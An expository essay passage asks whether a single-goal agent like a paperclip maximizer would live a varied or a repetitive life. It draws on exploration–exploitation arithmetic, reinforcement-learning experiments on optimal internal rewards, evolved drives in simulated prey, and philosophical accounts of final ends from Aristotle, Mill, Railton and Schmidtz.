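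With many untried methods, the search lasts longer but still ends. Suppose each method pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the best one found so far pays *y*. With *n* rounds to come after this one, another trial is worthwhile if

n × (1 − y)²/2 > y − 1/2

The left side is the expected gain in later rounds, because a new method beats *y* with probability 1 − y, and then by (1 − y)/2 on average. The right side is the expected loss in this round. With 10,000 rounds ahead, the agent should settle for a method that yields about 0.99, which takes about 100 trials on average to find. With a million rounds ahead, it should hold out for about 0.999, which takes about 1,000 trials. The longer-lived agent tries ten times as many methods, but spends only 0.1% of its time on them instead of 1%.

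The result depends on the ceiling of 1. Suppose instead that one method in 4 yields at least 2, one in 100 at least 10, one in 10,000 at least 100, and so on without limit. An agent that searches for as long as it is worthwhile then spends about 40% of its time searching, even if it has a very long time. A ceiling seems more realistic for the paperclip maximizer, since a ton of steel can make only a limited number of paperclips, whatever the method.

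Turner and colleagues' model also leads to repetition. If an agent can stay in either of two states, alternating between them never yields more reward than staying in the better one, because the average of two rewards can't exceed the larger. An agent that kept its options open by going right would choose one spot in the right-hand room and stay there forever.

### When the payoffs change

In the machine example, one trial is enough because the new machine never changes. Now suppose that after each round there is a 1% chance that it resets, and that each reset again makes it a good machine with probability 0.3 and a bad one otherwise. The agent has just tried it and got 0. After *k* rounds, the chance that it is good has risen to

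0.3 × (1 − 0.99^k)

A good machine now stays good for about 143 rounds on average, since each round has a 0.7% chance of turning it bad, so finding one is worth many failed checks. If the agent has a very long time ahead, its best policy is to use the machine while it pays 1 and, once it pays 0, to try it again every 27th round until it pays 1. This earns about 0.62 a round on average, while an agent that never tried it again would earn 0.5.

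The agent should explore less often if change is slower. With resets a hundred times rarer, it should check about every 260 rounds. But if the chance of a reset is above 3/7 per round, the agent should always stick to the familiar machine, because anything it learned by exploring would go out of date too soon to be useful.

So exploration can remain worthwhile forever, but it may not be very interesting. Using one machine for 26 rounds and checking another on the 27th is a routine. The agent can keep doing new things only if new options keep appearing, not just new values for the old ones.

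An agent can also have reason to vary its behavior because of changes it causes. Suppose it has two seams of iron ore, and each yields 10 tons on the first day of work and one ton less on each further day. Ten days on one seam would yield 55 tons, while five days on each would yield 80. The agent should switch between them even though it knows everything about both. The argument against alternating between two states doesn't apply because it assumes that a state's reward stays the same however often the agent visits.

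### Is boredom useful to any agent?

Some of Yudkowsky's readers reply that boredom is a universal instrumental value. They define it behaviorally, as a tendency not to keep sampling the same part of a space of possibilities. They argue that any agent needs this tendency to search a largely unexplored space efficiently, whatever its ends, and that the paperclip maximizer seems immune to boredom only because Yudkowsky imagines it after its search is over.

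*In Praise of Boredom* anticipates part of this reply. Yudkowsky accepts that every agent faces the exploration–exploitation tradeoff, but says human boredom is just one way to handle it, and not the most efficient. An ideal agent might not need to explore by trial if it could find better methods by abstract reasoning. He thinks people want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, and that evolution gave them this terminal value because exploring was useful.

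The two sides mostly agree about how a good search works. As its defenders predict, the agent with the resetting machine leaves a bad option and later returns to it. But this "boredom" is only as strong as the chance of learning something useful. In the original example it disappears after one round, and an agent that disliked repetition for its own sake would keep switching machines and lose paperclips.

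How repetitive an activity looks also depends on the level of description. Yudkowsky imagines a chess program with feelings that experiences every game as new until it sees its own code running the same routine to evaluate positions each time. People don't mind the repetition in breathing, or in changing their beliefs when they see new evidence. He thinks novelty matters between the lowest-level processes and the highest-level principles. The principle "Always use the best known method" never changes, but it can lead to very different activities in a mine, a laboratory and a war. Even at the levels in between, people differ, and one reader of the essay pointed out that some happily play the same racing game thousands of times.

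### Would its history be interesting?

A more optimistic view is that a paperclip maximizer would face many interesting problems. It would need new mathematics and engineering to use the matter in many galaxies. It might study the history of life to predict what other civilizations would do, and simulate possible conflicts with them. Some problems in mathematics are undecidable, which means that no single procedure solves every instance, so it might never run out of problems to solve.

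The last step is weak because the agent might not keep meeting new instances that matter for paperclips, even if no procedure solves every instance of a problem. It could avoid the hard ones, or accept an approximate answer if finding an exact one took more resources than it was worth. Games provide some evidence that getting closer to perfection reduces variety. Good players have more coherent strategies than beginners, but many of these disappear once someone works out the best play. Researchers have worked out perfect play for chess endgames with at most seven pieces, including kings, so players can look up the best moves in a table. The fastest way through a video game is sometimes to exploit a glitch that skips most of it, and a player who wanted only speed would use that glitch every time.

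Rivals make repetition less likely. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock will lose every round to an opponent who notices. The best defense is to choose at random, with a one-third chance of each move. An agent that maximizes a scalar reward doesn't need to randomize when its environment doesn't depend on its policy, but it does when an opponent predicts its choices. The player's moves then keep varying, but only at random among the same three options.

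Richer contests can produce new kinds of behavior. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders needed a new strategy whenever the seekers found a way around the old one. A paperclip maximizer surrounded by other powerful agents might also have to keep inventing new strategies. But defeating those rivals would presumably be one of its instrumental goals, and if it defeated them all, it would lose this reason to change.

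### Paying for variety

An agent that does many different things need not value variety. A paperclip maximizer would choose a monotonous plan over an inventive one if the monotonous plan made even one more paperclip. Someone who values novelty for its own sake would give up some paperclips for the inventive plan.

This difference matters most to people judging whether the agent's future would be a good one. A historian might find its early engineering fascinating, but the maximizer would abandon research once the expected improvement no longer justified the resources required. Its varied activities would therefore not guarantee that the variety would continue.

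Yudkowsky's forecast is most plausible for an agent that has no rivals, faces stable conditions and has a limited number of methods to choose from, none of them much better than the best it has already found. The forecast is also more plausible if the agent can divide its work among many similar sites, so that a factory design that works at one site works at the next. Continuing variety is more likely if resources run out unevenly, conditions differ from place to place, opponents adapt, or large improvements keep turning up, provided change is slow enough for the agent to benefit from what it learns.

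The agent with a million rounds tried about 1,000 methods but spent 99.9% of its time on one of them. Its life was richer than that of the agent with 10,000 rounds if we count the different things it did, but its typical day was more monotonous. That day could still involve thousands of coordinated steps, from digging ore to replacing worn tools, though they would all serve one end and be the same as the day before.

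## Does a limited agent serve one end better with several built-in goals?

The fitness maximizer from section 1 might need built-in hunger if it had too little foresight. Researchers in reinforcement learning have built simple agents to test whether extra goals of this kind help. They score each agent by a single objective but let it pursue something else.

### The optimal reward problem

Designers usually give an agent their own goal, so someone who wants worms eaten rewards the agent for eating worms. People seldom ask whether this is the best choice, as Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, point out. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had already turned the question into a search, which researchers call the *optimal reward problem*. They fix the objective and try out many *internal rewards*, meaning rewards that the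 agent is built to pursue. Then they keep the one that makes the agent score best on the objective:

r* = the r in R that maximizes E[F(h)]

Here R is the set of internal rewards the agent could use, h is the history of its whole life when it learns from r, and F(h) is the score of that life on the objective. The average covers chance events and a range of environments the agent might face. When the agent stands for an animal, the researchers call F its *fitness*. The agent tries to get as much r as it can and doesn't use F to choose its actions. The researchers use F to compare the results.

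If R includes the objective itself, the best internal reward in R does at least as well as the objective. Experiments are needed to show whether another reward does better.

The game with chocolate on the last of five squares suggests how several built-in goals could help a limited agent. Suppose the player can look only one move ahead. On the first three squares every move seems worthless, so the player wanders. But if the designer makes the squares rewarding in themselves, with more reward closer to the chocolate, the same player goes straight there. This requires the designer to know where the chocolate is. If it moved from game to game, the designer could reward only what helps in every game, such as looking in new places. Singh and colleagues similarly expected that in their experiments the internal reward would reflect what all the environments had in common, and each agent would learn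 the rest during its life.

### Thirst

In one experiment, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves its hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The food and water stay in the same corners throughout a life of 75,000 steps, but those corners vary between lives.

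The researchers tried 3,240 internal rewards, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the agent's reward by 0.04 per step. Every internal reward that beat the best eating-only reward included a penalty for thirst. Fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04, and agents with a much larger penalty drank plenty but ate too little.

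An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn to drink as a means to eating. Q-learning, the learning method in the experiment, eventually finds the best policy, but the agent may not live long enough to learn it. The penalty for thirst gives the agent a reason to drink before it has learned that drinking helps it eat.

### Playing with empty boxes

A box that has to be opened is a less obvious means to food than water is. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) put two boxes in randomly chosen corners of the same grid. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, which is the only time the agent can eat. Then the box opens fully and the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step.

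The agent's fitness is the number of meals it eats. The researchers tried about 54,000 internal rewards based on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. They tested each one with several learning rates and amounts of random exploration, which makes the comparison with eating-only rewards fairer.

When the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps, the best internal reward gave the agent 0.3 or 0.7 for having just eaten, depending on whether the other box was open too. It also gave 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box while the agent was still hungry. Agents with this reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, which was efficient because an open box took 10 steps on average to close and the trip was usually shorter. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some other internal rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but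 didn't stop to eat.

The researchers then doubled the agent's life to 20,000 steps and left the boxes empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could score in that half. The best internal reward was now 0.3 or 0.5 for having eaten, −0.01 for being hungry with a box half-open, and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. Opening a box was rewarding only in that it reduced the penalty from 0.05 to 0.01 for one step.

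That was enough to make the agent "play" with the empty boxes. It learned where they were, how to get from one to the other and how to open them, and it ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating received the same small penalty at every step of the first half, so it had no reason to prefer a box to a bare wall and had to learn about boxes after the food arrived.

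Designers sometimes use *shaping rewards*, which speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Singh and colleagues point out that the influence of these rewards fades with experience. A shaping reward for opening boxes might therefore wear off during the 10,000 steps without food, before it was any use. An instrumental goal could fade in the same way. An agent that opened boxes only to get food would reasonably lose interest in empty ones, and would then be unprepared when the food came. But if it knew that food would appear at step 10,000, it could practise for that reason alone and would need no built-in liking for boxes.

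### Worms out of sight

Sorg and colleagues built an agent with a different limitation. It lives on a 3 × 3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's only goal is for the agent to eat as many worms as possible.

The agent can plan as far ahead as it needs to, but it can see the worm only when they are on the same square. It predicts what will happen by counting what followed each action in the past. It treats what it currently sees as the whole situation, so it has no record of which corridors it has already checked.

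The researchers searched for the best mixture of a reward for eating and a reward for novelty, and found

r = 0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing from the novelty term, while an action last taken ten steps ago earns about 0.89. The agent can therefore get about six times as much reward for doing something it hasn't done lately as for eating.

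| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating worms | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Rewarded for eating and novelty | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Tracks its uncertainty about where the worm is | 0.1153 | 9 |

The agent rewarded only for worms typically eats one or two and then gets stuck. Because it found a worm at the end of one corridor, it expects to find another there. But the new worm is in a different corridor and stays there until the agent eats it, so the agent can keep checking the wrong place indefinitely.

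Comparing the first and third rows exaggerates the benefit of the novelty reward, because the agent in the first row does far worse than chance. It acts at random only when several actions look equally good, and occasional random moves would probably have freed it. The agent with the novelty reward eats about 12 times as many worms as the random agent, which is a better benchmark.

A taste for novelty doesn't suit every limitation. In another of their experiments, the agent always knows where the worm is, but its location sensor can't distinguish the two squares of a dark room in the middle of the grid. Rewarded only for worms, it keeps entering and leaving the room on the same side, because it expects to come out on the other side some of the time. The best internal reward has three parts:

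- a weight of 0.267 on eating;
- a weight of −0.963 on places where the agent's predictions have recently been wrong;
- a weight of 0.047 on actions it has seldom tried.

With this reward, the agent takes the long way round and eats 0.0895 worms per step. An agent rewarded only for eating worms eats 0.0138 per step, and the best possible route around the room yields 0.0903. The reward includes a small amount for untried actions because the agent's predictions are bad everywhere at first, and without it the agent might avoid exploring.

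These weights also worked in a different grid, where a giant fan blew the agent away from the worm. There the agent ate 0.0782 worms per step, close to the 0.0806 it ate with weights chosen for that grid and more than twice the 0.0335 it ate when rewarded only for worms. This is some evidence that a built-in goal can compensate for a weakness in the agent and not just fit one layout.

### When extra goals stop helping

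If built-in goals make up for an agent's limits, they should matter less as those limits disappear. Sorg and colleagues tested this in the corridors by letting the agent see the worm from anywhere but limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best mixture of eating and novelty rewards.

With a planning depth of 0, the agent doesn't plan and acts randomly whatever its reward. At depths between 0 and 8, the novelty reward helps it search when the worm is too far away for it to plan a route there. In some cases this reward helps at least as much as two more steps of planning. At a depth of 8 the benefit disappears, because the agent can always plan far enough ahead to reach a worm and already behaves optimally when rewarded only for eating.

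Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of unlimited agents in general. Such an agent could already maximize the designer's objective, so giving it a different internal reward couldn't improve the result. In *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), the economists Samuelson and Swinkels go further, concluding that if people fully understood how the world works, desiring only to have as many descendants as possible would serve their reproductive success strictly better than also giving weight to eating and sex. If people lack that understanding, valuing such intermediate things directly can improve their reproductive success.

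The extra goals are therefore often second best. In the corridors with hidden worms, the agent that tracked its uncertainty ate about 55% more worms than the one with a built-in preference for novelty. But tracking uncertainty takes memory and computation, and an agent in a world larger than nine squares may not have enough of them.

### Four searched drives

Trying every internal reward in a large set is practical only in very small worlds. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that gradually improves an agent's internal reward while the agent learns. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used automated search to find drives for agents that solve small puzzles with keys, doors and boxes.

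The agents had a reward for solving the puzzle and four further drives: to see new views, pick things up, put them down, and open or close doors and boxes. Each drive worked somewhat like hunger, with three numbers setting how strong it was, how much each event relieved it, and how fast it returned. Metoyer searched over these twelve numbers, comparing candidates on two puzzles.

The best reward from the main search method gave the agent something for the first pickup, the first drop and the first door or box in each attempt, after which those three drives stayed satisfied. Only the drive to see new views came back, and it took about 258 steps to return in full. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the whole of training:

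| Puzzle | Puzzle reward only | With the four drives |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, used in the search | 0.286 | 0.837 |
| UnlockPickup, used in the search | 0.003 | 0.349 |
| KeyCorridor, not used in the search | 0.004 | 0.457 |

The last row is the most important because the search could not have tailored the drives to that puzzle, but it is only one puzzle. An earlier hand-designed reward did better on it (0.768), but that reward included information about which key and door mattered. The drives were harmful when Metoyer added a free action that satisfied all of them at once.

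Having several drives may help an agent partly because they favor different actions. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) compared an agent that had a separate module for each bodily need with one that handled all its needs in a single network. The modular agent learned faster and needed less built-in exploration. The paper's explanation is that when one module exploits what it knows, the others get to explore. For example, an agent on its way to a familiar pool might come across food it would never have looked for.

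### Hunger, curiosity and fear

Natural selection resembles the optimal reward problem, with reproductive success as the objective. It has produced animals that feel hunger, curiosity and boredom, and that generally eat, explore and look for something new without thinking about descendants. The reward for actions not taken recently is a crude form of boredom. It remains useful in the corridors because the worm keeps moving, so the agent should never stop exploring.

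One could object that animals learn to be curious because exploring leads to food, which would make curiosity an instrumental goal. The psychologist Clark Hull held a theory of this kind in the 1940s. He thought that all behavior served a few bodily drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, either directly or through learned associations. Singh and colleagues review the evidence that led most psychologists to reject this account of curiosity:

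- Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one.
- Monkeys work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward, and press a bar for the chance to look out of a window.
- Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it leads to food or comfort.
- A learned association usually wears off unless the animal keeps getting the reward it predicts, but the appeal of exploring does not.

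The last point is close to a direct test of whether a goal is instrumental. An animal that explored only to find food should lose interest when exploring stopped producing any.

In the experiments with boxes and worms, researchers chose the objective and ran the search. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) replaced both with simulated births and deaths. Their prey gain energy from food, spend it on moving, and reproduce if they have enough. They die if they run out of energy or a predator catches them, and the risk of death also rises with age. Each newborn inherits four reward weights from its parent, with random mutations. These weights set how rewarding it is to eat, to move, to see other prey and to see a predator. The newborn inherits no learned behavior, so it must learn how to get these rewards.

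The weights started close to zero. Over nearly 500 generations, the prey in all five runs evolved positive rewards for eating and moving, and in most runs they also evolved one for seeing other prey. In three runs, most prey evolved something like fear, a negative reward for seeing a predator. Inborn fear has an advantage over learned fear because a predator may kill an animal before it can learn. In the other two runs, most prey found predators attractive, but they also strongly liked company, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups may have reduced the need for individual fear.

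Selection can favor different sets of drives even under the same conditions. In one run, a sociable lineage and a more fearful, solitary one lived side by side for millions of steps before the fearful one became more numerous. The drives also changed with the environment. Prey evolved to be more fearful and sociable when predators had larger mouths, and more of them were solitary when food was scarce. When the researchers replaced the predators with harmful but usually survivable pits, the animals in every run evolved to like the sight of the pits, probably because uneaten food collected around them.

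These results don't show that four drives are better than one, because Kanagawa and Doya chose the four kinds of reward and did not test animals with fewer. Random mutation also pushes weights away from zero whether or not they are useful. The changes from one environment to another are better evidence that selection shaped the drives.

### Whose end is it?

The worm-eating agent plans with a reward function that has two terms, eating and novelty. If the designer put an endless supply of worms in one corridor, the agent would still spend most of its time elsewhere, because it doesn't explore to find worms. So it has two terminal values, even though the reward function adds them into a single number.

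The designer has one terminal value, the number of worms eaten. The agent's taste for novelty is only a means to that end, and the designer would remove it on finding that it reduced the number. The agent would have no such reason to give it up. A paperclip maximizer could likewise build mining robots with limited foresight and make them curious about new tunnels and averse to unpredictable ones. Its own utility function would still have one term, even if its robots' utility functions had several.

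Bowling and colleagues make a similar separation in their work on the reward hypothesis. They allow the designer to judge an agent by observations the agent doesn't have. For example, a designer watching from above could count worms in corridors that the agent can't see into.

Evolution has no designer with an end in mind. Reproductive success explains why animals have their drives, but it is no one's terminal value, and it isn't simply one of the drives either. Singh and colleagues observe that sex is more directly related to reproductive success than childhood play is, but that both are only predictors of it. They conclude that drives such as hunger and drives such as curiosity differ only in degree.

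Someone might still argue that an animal has a single terminal value, such as its own pleasure, and that food and novelty are just ways of getting it. Philosophers similarly dispute whether people ever want to help others for the others' sake. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued that natural selection was unlikely to have given us purely selfish motives. In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, Stich finds none of their arguments convincing, though he thinks the best of them raises deep questions about how human motivation works.

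*The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (2022) makes a different argument, similar to the one for built-in rewards. A desire to help others for their own sake is adaptive if it is reliably useful from one generation to the next, because then nobody has to learn it. This would explain why selection might favor such a desire, but whether people have it depends on how their minds work. Selection of all an animal's drives by a single criterion doesn't determine how many things the animal wants for their own sake.

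This is easier to tell when the designer and the agent are separate, as in the experiments. They can also be the same person, as when someone deliberately adopts a further end because they expect it to serve one they already have.

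## Can having several final ends be a means to a single one?

In *Choosing Ends* (2008), Schmidtz explains that someone can want to run two miles in several ways. They may enjoy running, which makes the run a final end, the philosophers' term for a terminal value. They may want to be healthier, which makes the run an instrumental goal. Or they may want aerobic exercise, which makes the run what Schmidtz calls a *constitutive* end, because running two miles is itself exercise rather than a means to it.

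Several final ends might be parts of a larger one. Philosophers have found this idea in Aristotle and John Stuart Mill. A person might also take up new final ends because having them helps with an old one, as when someone learns to love running for the sake of their health.

### Buying a club and sinking a putt

Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, uses golf to distinguish a cause of an end from a constituent of it. A golfer buys a club in order to play golf, and also putts in order to play golf. Buying the club happens before the game and helps to bring it about, whereas putting is one of the things a game of golf consists of. A golfer who borrowed the same club could play the same game without the purchase. In the same way that a golfer putts in order to play golf, someone might play golf for the sake of a good holiday, because golf is part of what makes the holiday good.

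Suppose the value of a holiday to someone is

golf + swimming + company

with each scored by how much they care about it. The club affects how much golf there is, but it doesn't appear in the sum. If a friend lends them one, the holiday is as good as before. If rain stops the golf, the holiday is worse unless there is more of something else.

Being part of an end doesn't make an activity a final end. Schmidtz notes that putting on a tie can be part of putting on a suit, and someone may wear a suit only to get through a job interview. A person could even love golf for its own sake but find putting dull. Ackrill makes the more specific claim that happiness consists of activities that are ends in themselves, so people can pursue them both for their own sake and for the sake of happiness.

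A useful test, which Richardson (1992) finds in Aristotle, is whether we would still welcome a thing if it brought us nothing further. Few golfers, for example, would welcome a club they could never use.

### Aristotle's highest good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* lists three characteristics of the good Aristotle is looking for. It is desirable for itself, it is not desirable for the sake of any other good, and all other goods are desirable for its sake. Aristotle thinks everyone agrees to call this good *eudaimonia*, which translators usually render as "happiness". Ackrill considers "the best possible life" a closer translation, which would explain how people can all want eudaimonia and still disagree about what it is.

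Aristotle observes that bridle-making serves riding, riding serves generalship, and generalship serves statesmanship. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, he argues, the series would never end and our desire would be "empty and vain". Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, points out that this shows only that we desire something for itself, not that there is only one such thing.

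Hardie thinks Aristotle confused two conceptions of a single end. A *dominant* end is one object that a person wants above all others and organizes their life around. His examples are Disraeli's political ambition and Henry James's dedication to the novel, and he thinks very few people live this way. An *inclusive* end is a plan for satisfying many desires together. The person notices that some aims matter more than others, some take more to achieve, and some conflict, and tries to achieve the most important ones as fully as possible.

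Hardie thinks Aristotle should have defined happiness as an inclusive end, and that he came close when he wrote that happiness can't be one good among others, since adding even the smallest good would then improve it. But Aristotle explicitly makes philosophy the dominant end. Hardie objects that the best life can't consist in gaining one object by giving up all the rest, which "would be too high a price to pay even for philosophy."

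An inclusive end depends on the ends it includes. Hardie calls it a secondary end, the harmonious achievement of primary ends. Someone with no other desires would therefore have nothing to harmonize. A dominant end, by contrast, could in principle be the only thing a person wants for its own sake.

Even someone with a single final end couldn't pursue it all the time. Hardie imagines a state that values only theoretical study. It might still have to order an astronomer to leave his observatory, because unrestricted study could hinder the measures that make study possible. A person with a ruling passion must likewise restrain it when indulging it would defeat its aim. In such a state, the astronomer's other duties would be instrumental goals, however many he had.

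Ackrill argues that Aristotle did mean happiness to be inclusive. He compares it to breakfast. Bacon may be better than either eggs or tomatoes, but all three together make a better breakfast than any one of them. Happiness is best in the same way, because it includes everything desirable in itself.

Richard Kraut disagrees in *Aristotle on the Human Good* (1989). In *Aristotle's Eudaimonia and Two Conceptions of Happiness* (2010), Grech quotes Kraut's conclusion that happiness consists in one good, the excellent use of theoretical reason, and that every other good is desirable for its sake. Kraut takes "for the sake of" to mean that a lower good helps to bring about a higher one and that the higher good sets the standard for the lower, as when a rider tells the bridle-maker what kind of bridle to make. On this reading, nothing can improve happiness, because happiness is contemplation alone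 and adding a different good doesn't produce more contemplation.

Grech sees a difficulty in this. If there is no limit to what contemplation adds to a life, a person who stops contemplating in order to act justly or generously seems worse off for it. Yet Aristotle says that the contemplative person, who lives among other people, will choose to act well.

Neither reading of Aristotle gives a person only one terminal value. Kraut's hierarchy has a middle level of goods, such as honor and virtue, that are desirable both in themselves and for the sake of something higher, so an agent can have a single highest end and still have several terminal values. If honor stopped helping anyone to contemplate, a person with this hierarchy would still want it for itself, whereas the paperclip maximizer would have no reason to want steel if steel stopped helping it to make paperclips.

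### Mill on money and virtue

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill holds that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He recognizes that people also desire virtue, which his opponents take to refute him. He replies that people can and should love virtue for itself, not only as a means, and that for those who do, it has become part of their happiness.

Mill explains how this happens with the example of money. At first money is no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and its whole worth lies in what it will buy. People come to associate it with the things it buys, and some end up wanting it for itself. Their desire to possess money can be stronger than their desire to spend it, and can keep growing while their desires for those things fade. Mill says the means has then become part of the end, and sometimes a more important part than anything it was once used to get.

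One could object that this gives up the idea of a single end. The miser used to want money only as a means to happiness, but now he wants each for its own sake. Calling money "part of happiness" may just give two ends one name, like the "stationery score" for paperclips and stamps in section 1.

Mill's defence is that the parts have something in common. The miser is happy to have money and unhappy when he fails to get it, and the same is true of people who love music, health or virtue. Mill believes that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are one psychological fact with two names.

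Even if pleasure is what the parts have in common, the miser may not want money only as a means to pleasure. Korsgaard distinguishes being an end from being intrinsically good, which allows something to be good only because it is pleasant without being a mere means to pleasure. For example, someone may stop listening to a piece of music once it no longer pleases them, even though until then they wanted the music itself and not a separate feeling it produced.

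This supports Mill's claim that the miser wants money as an end, but it doesn't show how many ends he has. Suppose his gold gives him 10 units of pleasure a year, and someone offers to trade it for music lessons that would give him 11. If pleasure is all he wants for its own sake, he should accept, just as a paperclip maximizer would trade one mine for a slightly better one. If he refuses because he would lose the gold, he has a terminal value besides pleasure.

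Mill could answer that a miser who refuses must find the idea of the gold more pleasant. He calls it "a physical and metaphysical impossibility" to desire anything except in proportion as its idea is pleasant. But he also says that whether people desire only what pleases them is a question of fact that we must settle by observing ourselves and others. If every refusal proves that the gold was more pleasant, no observation could count against his claim. Schmidtz makes the same complaint about the theory that people help others only for the "psychic" rewards. He adds that people get these rewards only if they care about others, which the theory denies.

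Mill can keep happiness as the single end in two ways. If only the amount of pleasure matters, happiness is a utility function with one term, and money and virtue could be replaced by anything equally pleasant. If a person also cares which pleasures he gets, happiness is an inclusive end with several terms. Mill's remark that each ingredient is "desirable in itself, and not merely when considered as swelling an aggregate" fits the inclusive version better.

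*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* argues that utility theory excludes the inclusive version because it treats all particular ends as instruments for maximizing utility, even though they could in principle be parts of happiness. The argument works if utility is a kind of satisfaction that the agent wants. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is only a number that describes the agent's preferences, so someone who loves her children and her garden isn't using them to raise it.

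### When aiming at happiness gets in the way

Mill also has a practical reason for approving of people who love virtue for itself. He says a mind that doesn't love virtue this way is not in the state that best promotes the general happiness. People need to rely on one another's conduct, and feelings of pleasure and pain are too unsteady to make that conduct reliable. The love of virtue is useful because it doesn't depend on a fresh calculation of happiness each time.

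In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick wrote that the impulse towards one's own pleasure defeats its own aim when it is too strong, which he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism. For example, a concertgoer who keeps checking whether they are enjoying themselves will probably enjoy the music less. Sidgwick didn't think this ruled out aiming at pleasure, because someone who understands the danger can let other interests absorb them for a while.

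Schmidtz gives a different explanation of why happiness is hard to aim at. He argues that people become happy by achieving things they care about independently of their happiness, and that without this independent concern, the achievement would give them nothing to be happy about. A student who tells him she wants to be a professional philosopher seems to have something to live for, whereas a student who says all she wants is to be happy seems to still need to find it.

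These explanations have different consequences for an agent with one terminal value. If the trouble is distraction, the concertgoer can treat listening closely as a way to get pleasure, and needs no second terminal value. But if happiness comes from getting things one wants for their own sake, someone whose only terminal value was happiness would have to acquire others to be happy. Both explanations are probably right about some pleasures. Enjoying a warm bath doesn't seem to require wanting anything else for its own sake, while pride in a child's recovery requires caring about the child.

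A paperclip doesn't depend on its maker's desires in this way, since it exists whatever its maker wanted. A paperclip maximizer might still benefit from having other final ends if it had limits like those that built-in rewards made up for in the experiments with worms and boxes, or if other agents cared about its motives.

### Juan and Linda

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton asks whether someone committed to the best overall results can also have real personal attachments. He describes a *sophisticated consequentialist*, who wants to lead the life that does the most good but doesn't make every decision by calculating how much good it will do. Such a person may act out of love for his wife. But he would try to change his way of life if he came to believe that he could do more good by living differently.

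In Railton's example, Juan and Linda live in different cities and normally see each other every other week. When Linda seems depressed, Juan makes an extra trip to be with her. The fare could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village, which might have done more good. Railton accepts that the trip may therefore be wrong by consequentialist standards. But Juan may still have the character he ought to have, because he might do less good over his lifetime if he were always ready to abandon Linda for a better cause.

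Suppose Juan's devotion does 50 units of good over his life and makes him miss one chance to do 10 units more. He still does 40 units more good than someone who takes that chance but is incapable of devotion. It would be best to have the devotion and also take the chance, for a total of 60, but Railton's argument assumes that people can't switch their affections on and off that precisely.

Juan can love Linda for her own sake even if he would reconsider the marriage on discovering that it did harm. His readiness to reconsider limits his devotion, but avoiding harm isn't the purpose of that devotion. Similarly, a parent may play chess in the evenings only if the children are asleep, but doesn't play so that they will be asleep.

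Ward and colleagues' test for intentions can be applied to Juan. If someone guaranteed that the world would contain just as much good whether or not Juan visited Linda, a man who visited her only to increase that good would have no reason to go, but Juan would still go. He therefore has a terminal value that isn't simply the total good, though his concern for the total good sets limits on it. Railton's own conception of the good also includes several intrinsic goods, so his sophisticated consequentialist doesn't start with a one-term utility function.

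### How Kate becomes a surgeon

Frankfurt argues in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (2009, first published in 1992) that final ends are useful partly because of the activity they require. In a case Schmidtz quotes, someone could do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. Frankfurt thinks a life devoted to pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a less valuable end that required complex and varied activity. A paperclip maximizer with a button that made paperclips would have no objection to a life spent pressing it. But someone who also wants a meaningful life can have reason to adopt an end because it is difficult.

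Schmidtz sets out to show how a person could rationally choose a final end, using nothing beyond ordinary reasoning about means and ends. Philosophers often assume that such reasoning has to take final ends as given. His argument runs as follows:

1. Kate is a teenager who wants to settle on a career but doesn't know which one.
2. She can achieve this only by coming to have another end, such as becoming a surgeon. Schmidtz calls an end like hers *maieutic*, after Socrates's "midwifery", because people give birth to other ends in the process of achieving it.
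3. Choosing surgery is therefore a means to an end she already has, so she can choose it rationally.
4. Her reason for choosing an end doesn't have to be her reason for pursuing it afterwards.
5. Once she has settled on surgery, she has achieved her earlier end, so she no longer has to pursue surgery in order to achieve it.
6. If she comes to pursue surgery for its own sake, it is a final end, even though she chose it as a means.

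If Kate wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to be one when she stopped caring about prestige. Her desire to settle on a career is different because it is supposed to go away once she has chosen one. It returns only if she gives up surgery and longs for something new.

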